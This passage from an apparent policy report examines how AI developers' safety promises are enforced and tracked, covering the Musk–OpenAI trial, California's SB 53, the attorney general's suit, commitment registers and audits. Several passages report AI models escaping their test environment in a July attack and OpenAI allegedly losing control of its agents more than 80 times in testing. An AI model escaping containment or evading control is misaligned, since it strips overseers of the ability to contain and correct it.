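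The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had turned a charity into a business for the benefit of insiders. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given his money without conditions, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. They denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and said Musk had sued because he could not control it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit structure undone and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

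The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so broadly he had to show that he could not have brought the claim before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." His side replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. This argument had some merit, because there was no evidence that Altman had told him how high those limits were or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit.

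On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. As a result, no court has decided whether the emails and donations created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI broke it. Both sides nevertheless spoke as if these questions had been settled. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", while Musk posted that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

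Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but by early December 2026 there was no clear report that he had. A party can normally appeal only once a case is over, so an appeal could be delayed by the claims Gonzalez Rogers set aside for a later phase and by OpenAI's counterclaims. An appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that when Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on those. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

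Recipients with far less money than Musk can learn from his timing. A dated reminder to a company also proves that the recipient was worried by that date, and a recipient who then waits several years may lose the right to sue, however good the case.

### A California law that makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and this duty can be enforced without proof that anyone relied on the framework. Developers choose most of the framework's rules themselves and can change them, but they must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's most advanced models, and about whether a large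 developer is complying with its framework. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition covers statements outside formal documents, so an executive could presumably violate it in an interview.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised in the framework to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model a tier from one to three, which would determine the safeguards.

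In September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released three models without these tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anyone can check this in the safety reports that came with the models, and Forlini found no tiers in them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That reasonably explains why there are two documents, and the older one can produce serious findings, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for hacking under it. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't answer the whole complaint. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, and the July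 attack on Hugging Face shows that this was an important omission. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and a court would then have to decide whether the framework also required it to publish them.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each model counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing tier does. Either sum is tiny for a company valued at $852 billion. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

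The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, so a watchdog that finds a violation can do little except publish it.

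As of early December there was no public sign of a penalty over the missing tiers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has instead acted on the Hugging Face attack. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. SB 53 could still figure in the case, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

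In the suit, Bonta seeks to penalise OpenAI for its safety assurances, including ones made outside any framework. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI said that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

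If Bonta wins, companies will have to be more careful when they describe their current safeguards, but the case would do less to enforce promises about the future. Neither it nor SB 53 would make xAI release Grok 3's weights or make a developer give an evaluator the four weeks it had promised. A company can also avoid a duty under SB 53 by leaving a promise out of its framework, and lawyers who expect the attorney general to read the framework have good reason to keep it short and flexible. The act could therefore leave more promises in blog posts and interviews, where a company faces no penalty for honestly changing its mind.

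### OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general

Officials can also insist on an enforceable promise when a company needs something from them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop it. They obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan.

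OpenAI's commitments to California are in a memorandum it signed with Attorney General Bonta's office on 27 October 2025. The memorandum has a named recipient and written terms, at least one of which has a deadline. Bonta's decision not to object was "contingent upon the accuracy" of what OpenAI had told him (California Attorney General's Office, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG*, 2025). If OpenAI misled him or broke the terms, he could reverse that decision or sue. The public can't enforce the memorandum and would have to persuade him to do so.

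A year later, the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI harshly. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, probably wrote it. The site refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and a press release from the Economic Security Project describes such a letter from the coalition. LAist reports that the coalition had wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent nonprofit, so it was unlikely to favor the compromise. The next table applies this report's statuses to four of the terms.

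| Term | Evidence from the first year | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, 48 days before the deadline | Kept |
| Give the nonprofit's safety committee proper staff and resources | Critics doubt it, but have little direct evidence | Cannot be verified |
| Consider only the mission, and not profit, in decisions on safety and security | The directors deliberate in private | Cannot be verified |
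| Keep OpenAI in California | There is no sign of a move | Kept so far |

The report card acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for the new director but says it missed the intent, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the memorandum, but OpenAI didn't break its promise, since the memorandum called for one more independent director and OpenAI appointed one. The critics also suggest that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits, but even with that motive, OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

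The attack gives more weight to their doubts about the safety committee. A well-staffed committee might have noticed that models were escaping from their test environment, but it might also have missed it, and the attack alone doesn't show how many people the committee had. Not For Private Gain considers the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions the most important concession. It is also one of the hardest to check, because it is imprecise even in a legal document. A director can vote for a risky test and sincerely say that it served the mission. Bonta can demand records that outsiders can't see, but he would still have to judge the director's motives.

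### The FTC's demands and the price of a false filing

On 14 October 2026, the FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic. These demands work much like subpoenas and let the agency collect evidence before it decides whether to sue. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC wants documents about the companies' safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

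The demands could give the FTC evidence that trackers lack, such as internal messages it can compare with a public statement about safeguards from the same week. The public may see little of this evidence unless the agency sues or settles, because the agency generally has to keep such material confidential. The demands are not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

A company that sells shares to the public faces much greater liability for false statements. It has to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can claim their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors who signed it can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The 1995 protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

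Suppose a company sells 600 million shares at $100 each and falsely describes its safety testing in the registration statement. The truth comes out and the price falls to $90. Buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or $6 billion in all, unless the company proved that something else caused the fall. Under SB 53, the penalty for the same false description might be $1 million.

OpenAI is preparing for a public offering, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinise Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. He has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, and a registration statement would normally have to describe large deals between OpenAI and those companies. By contrast, no lawyer had to check the two-sentence answer about equity that he gave Kennedy in 2023.

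Filings are a limited way to hold companies to informal promises. Lawyers fill them with warnings that plans may change, so a firm promise in an interview may become only a possibility in the filing. Only investors can recover money, and only if the falsehood mattered to them as investors. A broken promise to an evaluator might not affect the share price. But safety seems to matter to some investors. Anthropic's shares rose after news of its safety delay in November, and if investors later sued over a false claim about safeguards, they could cite that rise as evidence that the claim mattered.

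## How can a promise be made to last and be checked?

Courts don't enforce most informal promises, so how long one lasts depends largely on how well the two sides write it down. A commitment register is a dated list of promises that records each one's exact wording, owner, deadline, evidence and status. Suppose that on 12 January 2027 an AI developer's chief scientist emails the director of a public testing institute: "We will give your institute early access to our next model." Every gap in that sentence has caused trouble in real cases.

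The promise of "early access" to the "next model" doesn't specify how many days early. "Access" could mean use of the model with its safeguards off, or a chat window with a daily limit. The developer might not count a model it calls "experimental", as Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its "next model". Nobody at the developer has the job of arranging the access, and the chief scientist may not have asked the people who schedule releases.

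### From an email to a register entry

The institute should reply with proposed definitions within days, while the chief scientist still remembers what the email meant. Two weeks later the two sides might agree on this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "We will give your institute early access to our next model." Email from the developer's chief scientist to the institute's director, 12 January 2027 |
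| "Next model" | The first new general-purpose model that the developer releases after 12 January 2027 |
| "Release" | The first day on which anyone outside the developer, apart from safety testers, can use the model, whatever label the developer gives it |
| "Early access" | At least 28 days of use before release, with safeguards off on request, including at least 7 days with the exact version due for release |
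| Trigger | The developer sets a provisional release date and tells the institute within 3 days |
| Deadline | Access starts at least 28 days before release |
| Owners | Developer: head of model releases. Institute: head of testing |
| Successor clause | Whoever takes over the post or its duties takes over the promise, and confirms this in writing within 14 days. The promise also passes to any company that buys the developer and any body that replaces the institute |
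| Evidence | Access logs and dated emails, which both sides keep |
| Amendment | Both owners agree in writing before the trigger, and both registers keep the old wording |
| Expiry | When the two sides finish auditing the release, or on 31 December 2029 if there has been no release |
| Status | Not yet due |

The promise's owner is a post rather than a named person because people leave. The successor clause also covers the institute, since the British and American testing institutes both changed their names and priorities in 2025. The clause is not a contract, so a company that buys the developer could still ignore it. But if the company had seen the register before the sale, it couldn't plausibly claim not to have known about the promise.

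The trigger is a step the release team has to take anyway, so nobody needs to remember the promise unprompted. The expiry date, which the 2023 White House commitments lack, stops people from arguing for years about whether the promise still applies.

A promise to send a senator a list wouldn't need an entry this long. It would be enough to record the wording, the person responsible and a date.

### The audit a year later

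On 12 January 2028 the two owners review the logs. In September the developer had set a release date of 18 October 2027. But on 4 October its sales staff gave 50 business customers a "preview" of a version the institute had never seen.

| Term | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the institute the date within 3 days | The developer set the date on 1 September and emailed the institute on 2 September | Kept |
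| 28 days of use before release | The institute had access from 20 September, 14 days before the preview | Partly kept |
| 7 days with the exact version | The institute did not have the preview version before the customers did | Broken |
| Safeguards off on request | The institute asked on 21 September and the developer switched them off on 22 September | Kept |
| New owner confirms within 14 days | The head of model releases left on 30 June and the successor wrote on 9 July | Kept |

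The overall status is "partly kept". The developer objects that the preview was only a trial. If the deadline is counted back from the launch on 18 October, the institute had the model for exactly 28 days, and had the launch version for the last seven. With only the original email, the institute would struggle to answer this objection. The agreed definition of "release" answers it, because the preview went to 50 customers outside the developer, and calling it a trial makes no difference.

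The letter of 9 July also rules out the excuse that the new head of releases didn't know. It doesn't show whether the sales staff knew. If they didn't, the next entry should also make any customer preview a trigger. A next entry is needed because the chief scientist promised access to only one model.

### Who keeps the register?

Both the company and the recipient should keep a register of promises, because a company might leave out a promise that has become inconvenient, and a recipient might remember a hope as a promise. If they exchange copies twice a year, they can find any disagreement while the people who wrote the relevant emails are still around. Neither register will contain a promise that nobody reported, so the company needs a rule that anyone who promises something to an outsider records it within, say, a week. People will break this rule, especially senior people speaking on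 stage, so a recipient who hears such a promise should report it to the company.

Under a handover checklist, anyone leaving a post first reviews the promises assigned to it, and their successor writes to each recipient. This fails when a company dismisses someone without notice or closes a whole team, so a department that outlasts most teams, such as the company secretary's, should get an automatic notice whenever a post with promises assigned to it becomes vacant.

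Board sign-off is for the few promises that commit substantial resources, such as a fifth of a company's computing power. It prevents an executive from promising something the company never agreed to, and it records the approval in the board's minutes. But the board can later drop the promise, and its members can change, as when OpenAI replaced most of its directors within days in November 2023.

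### Archives and version histories

A promise on a public page needs a copy saved the day it appears, somewhere the company does not control. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine will save most pages on request. A second archive is a sensible precaution, because a site's owner can ask the Internet Archive to remove its copies. When Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on the White House commitments, they found that companies often took documents down or placed them several layers deep on their websites.

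Copies kept by others also need checking. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the commitments in plain text, with a warning that the copy is unofficial and may lack footnotes and tables. The official copy, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is still available on the archived Biden White House website, but it is the July text and doesn't include September's change to which models were covered.

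A register should hold the document itself, because accounts of an agreement can differ even on its title. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called the September 2026 agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

A version history records every change to a text with its date. Programmers routinely keep one for their code, and a company could publish its promises the same way at almost no cost. Anyone who looked could then see silent edits, though experience in medicine suggests that few people look. Researchers register what a clinical trial will measure before it begins. Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their original plans, which the journals had mostly not checked. Only nine trials had reported their outcomes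 as planned, and the average trial had added about five new ones without disclosing it.

### Fingerprints for confidential promises

An evaluator that has signed a non-disclosure agreement can't publish its register, but it can still prove later that nobody has changed the wording. It can do this with a hash function, a public mathematical procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text changes nearly all of them. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to work out the text from its fingerprint, or to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

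The developer and the institute would use it like this:

1. They agree on the final text of the entry and save it as a plain text file.
2. They add a long random string to the file, and each side keeps an identical copy.
3. Each side runs its copy through the function and checks that the two fingerprints match.
4. Both publish the fingerprint on the same day, in places that neither can alter afterwards, such as a newspaper notice or several public archives.
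5. When confidentiality ends, either side publishes the file, and anyone can compute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

Without the random string, an outsider could guess the text. Someone who suspected that the promise was for one to twelve weeks of access, starting on any day of the year, in one of 20 likely wordings, would have only 87,600 versions to try, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

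Both sides have to publish the fingerprint, because one side alone could make fingerprints of several versions and later reveal whichever suited it. They also have to keep the file unchanged, since even one extra space would change the fingerprint. They might use two unrelated hash functions in case someone finds a flaw in one. AI models found weaknesses in other kinds of cryptography in 2026, although the White House repeated in December that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

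A matching fingerprint proves that the wording hasn't changed since publication, but checking whether the developer kept the promise still takes logs and an audit. The dispute over Anthropic's early assurances, however, is about wording. If Dario Amodei and one investor had agreed on a sentence in 2022 and published its fingerprint, either of them could have quickly settled the argument over Claude 3.

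A fingerprint also can't replace publication when outsiders need to judge the terms themselves, because it doesn't reveal them. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the Trump administration to release its framework for reviewing advanced models so that Congress could use it to write legislation.

### Reports on a fixed date

Scheduled reports cover even the promises that nobody asks about. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing the actions they took on each part. They want it to show what the company did differently because of the commitment, since a company can score well by promising what it was already doing. They also recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that it be tailored to the companies signing it. For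 example, companies that mostly don't develop models signed the 2023 commitments, which included protecting model weights. A promise to one institute, by contrast, is already tailored. The researchers found that a later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made or shared without consent, used some of these ideas.

Member governments of the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, publish numbered commitments in plans lasting about two years, and an independent researcher reviews each commitment. McMann did this for an American plan in *United States End Term Report 2015 2017*. Reviewers judge how much of each commitment the government completed, and separately whether the commitment made government more open. AI trackers could also judge completion and effect separately, because a developer could give an institute its full 28 days and then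 ignore everything the institute found.

Organizations that report on their own promises tend to list activities. The *Open Government action plan*, a page run by the US General Services Administration, lists evidence under each commitment. For a commitment on new rules about disclosing who owns companies, the evidence includes testimony to Congress and a meeting with banks in Kentucky and Ohio. These items show that officials were explaining the rules, but they reveal little about whether companies were following them.

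### Third-party assurance

In third-party assurance, an independent examiner reports on whether evidence supports a claim. For the fictional promise, the developer would claim that it gave the institute 28 days of access before release. The examiner would agree on the definitions, inspect the logs and emails, interview the people responsible for the promise on both sides, and publish an opinion but not the logs. This especially suits private promises, because the examiner can see confidential evidence that a tracker can't.

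An examiner's opinion is only as good as the question the developer asks. An examiner asked about "access before the October launch" would find that the developer had kept its word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this point about the September accord, which calls for outside auditors without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Readers should also be wary if the auditor helped design the controls it is judging. Desai's firm sells such audits, so she stands to gain from strict rules about who may do them, but her argument doesn't depend on her firm's honesty. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor warns that careless firms can undercut careful ones.

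There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms reported many readings as just within the legal limit when they were above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year trial with a regulator, which assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI companies' controls are harder to measure than smoke, so random repeat checks would be harder too. Paying auditors from a common fund would be easy to copy, but the accord leaves each company to hire its own.

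### Channels for employees

In the fictional example, any engineer at the developer who knew about the register entry and saw the customer preview scheduled for 4 October could have reported the conflict in September, when the developer still had time to move the date and keep its promise. Staff therefore need to be able to read the register and report a problem without going through the manager who caused it.

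In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for an end to agreements that stop people from criticising a company. But anonymity does little to protect an employee if only a few people knew about the promise. Whistleblower laws, including the protections in SB 53, mostly cover serious danger or illegal conduct, so they usually wouldn't cover a broken promise such as giving an institute 14 days instead of the promised 28.

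### "We will if the others do"

Some promises fail even though everyone remembers them, because it costs too much to be the only one keeping them. Suppose two developers would each prefer four more weeks of testing if the other also waits, but one that waits alone loses $10 million a week in sales. If a developer has promised to wait regardless and its rival goes ahead, it must either lose $40 million or break its promise. It can avoid that choice by promising to wait only if its rival does.

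A promise conditional on what rivals do may last longer under competition, because it already allows for the usual reason developers abandon unilateral promises. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for its 2026 retreat from its pause commitment. A promise to pause only if its rivals also paused would not have required Anthropic to pause alone, so it would not have needed to retreat.

But it would have needed the assurance from rivals that AI Lab Watch recommends. How much assurance a developer needs depends on how quickly it would notice a rival cheating. A developer that secretly breaks a joint delay gains about $1.4 million if its rival notices within a day and responds, and $120 million if the rival takes 12 weeks. Releases are public, so a promise to delay one can be checked with little more than signed texts and a calendar. Training happens out of sight, so a promise to pause it needs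 inspectors or shared, verified records of computing use. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading companies test each other's models before release. This would give rivals some information about each other's training, but only for nearly finished models.

The wording can also produce a deadlock. If every company promises to act once the others have acted, all of them can keep their promises forever by doing nothing. A common date solves this. For example, each company could promise to begin on 1 March if enough others have signed the same text by 1 February. Requiring "enough" signatures is better than requiring all of them, which gives every rival a veto. If each of four rivals has an 80% chance of signing, independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that all four sign and an 82% chance that at least three do. The Paris climate agreement used a similar threshold, taking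 effect once 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions had joined.

The evidence that conditional promises work better than unconditional ones is indirect. In a 2001 experiment with 44 students, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that half would put more money into a common pot if others did, while about 30% would put in nothing regardless of what others did. Companies with billions at stake may be more likely than students to act like the second group. Competitors that agree to delay their products may also need antitrust advice.

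Developers should probably not make early access for an institute conditional on their rivals giving it too. Early access places little burden on the developer and is useful even if only one company gives it. If a developer insists on this condition, the institute is unusually well placed to provide assurance, because it deals with all the rivals and can confirm, without revealing anything about their models, that they gave their 28 days.

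### The 2026 proposals

Most of these mechanisms need only two willing parties, but several proposals from 2026 would add a third. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for advanced AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

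Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. The three companies now plan to start a standards body themselves by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

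This authority is the only proposed new institution meant to deal with old promises. It would specify how companies should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily and set qualifications for auditors, according to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Those commitments are probably the well-known pledges, so a promise emailed to an institute would be out of scope unless members had to submit their registers. Companies can also weaken their own promises when they rewrite them as standards, so trackers should keep the original wording and compare the two.

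The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members under the supervision of a federal agency. The planned AI authority would have no compulsory membership and no supervisor, and according to the same account, Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside its first round of assessments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices like these would decide whether such a body worked.

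Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they can "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment can become "a checkbox exercise" unless someone is also responsible for fixing the problems identified.

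| Proposal | What it would check | Would it reach informal promises? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the September accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | No, unless the company adds its promises to the auditor's task |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Testing, incident reports and the carrying out of earlier voluntary commitments | Perhaps the public ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Safety practices and commitments, from inside the company | Yes, if the evaluators get a list of promises |
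| Six-month reports (Wang and colleagues) | Each part of a public commitment | Only those that the company chooses to include |

Embedded evaluators would be best placed to check a promise, since they could see the release calendar and the customer preview, but they would not know about one that a chief scientist had once emailed to an institute. All four proposals would work better if somebody first kept a register of such promises.

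### Does tracking make companies promise less?

Tracking might lead a company's lawyer to conclude that making no promise is safest and making a vague one is next safest. Existing scorecards already tend to make companies that say little look good, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks short. If tracking discourages promises that companies would have mostly kept, recipients end up worse off. Even an imperfect promise can be useful inside a company, as Holden Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy was.

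Climate pledges offer some support for this worry. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies with climate targets, and about a quarter did not plan to publicise them, which would leave outsiders with nothing to check. South Pole sells climate services and asked about plans rather than conduct, but the finding fits what many people in the field had noticed.

A different study suggests that companies have less to fear from missing a target than they think. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. They counted 88 (9%) that missed their target and another 31% that stopped mentioning it. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Companies get praise when they announce targets and almost no attention when the targets come due, which encourages careless promises. A register with a fixed audit date would draw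 some attention to the results.

Giving companies credit for the promises they keep is one way to make tracking attractive to them, and they evidently want that credit. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had a good history of "sticking to our commitments" and contrasted this with some competitors. Less than a year later, Anthropic loosened its best-known commitment. A tracker that had published which commitments Anthropic kept and which it dropped would have let listeners judge Amodei's claim, and would have made the claim more valuable if it was true.

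Developers must also face pressure when they decline to make a promise. An institute can ask every developer whether it will give 28 days of access before release, and publish the answers, with "no commitment" beside the names of those that decline. Animal welfare groups use similar pressure in their campaigns against battery cages. They press food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, criticise those that refuse, and publish who has met the deadline. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, reported in 2023 that companies had kept about nine in ten of the pledges that had come due. The alliance was assessing its own campaign, but companies went on making pledges with dates even though they knew their compliance was being tracked. AI developers face no comparable pressure from customers over an institute's access, so it would have to come mainly from governments,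 investors and large buyers.

The third remedy is to label each statement as an intention or a commitment, so that a company can say what it hopes to do without someone later accusing it of lying. In the White House's December statement, for example, hiring an auditor is a commitment, but holding the board meeting is an intention because each company "will aim to" hold it. A register should list both but count only commitments towards a fulfilment rate.

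Companies could respond by calling everything an intention, so trackers should publish how many statements of each kind a company makes. The evidence from AI so far is mixed. Stan reports that the signatories of the September accord added dates within about ten weeks, under plenty of scrutiny. According to LaCasse, the Dumfries House Principles commit companies to "a human-centred approach", which nobody could audit. No one seems to have compared AI companies' promises before and after trackers began scoring them. Counting the firm and soft statements made each year since 2023 would be a start, and most of the public statements are still in the archives.
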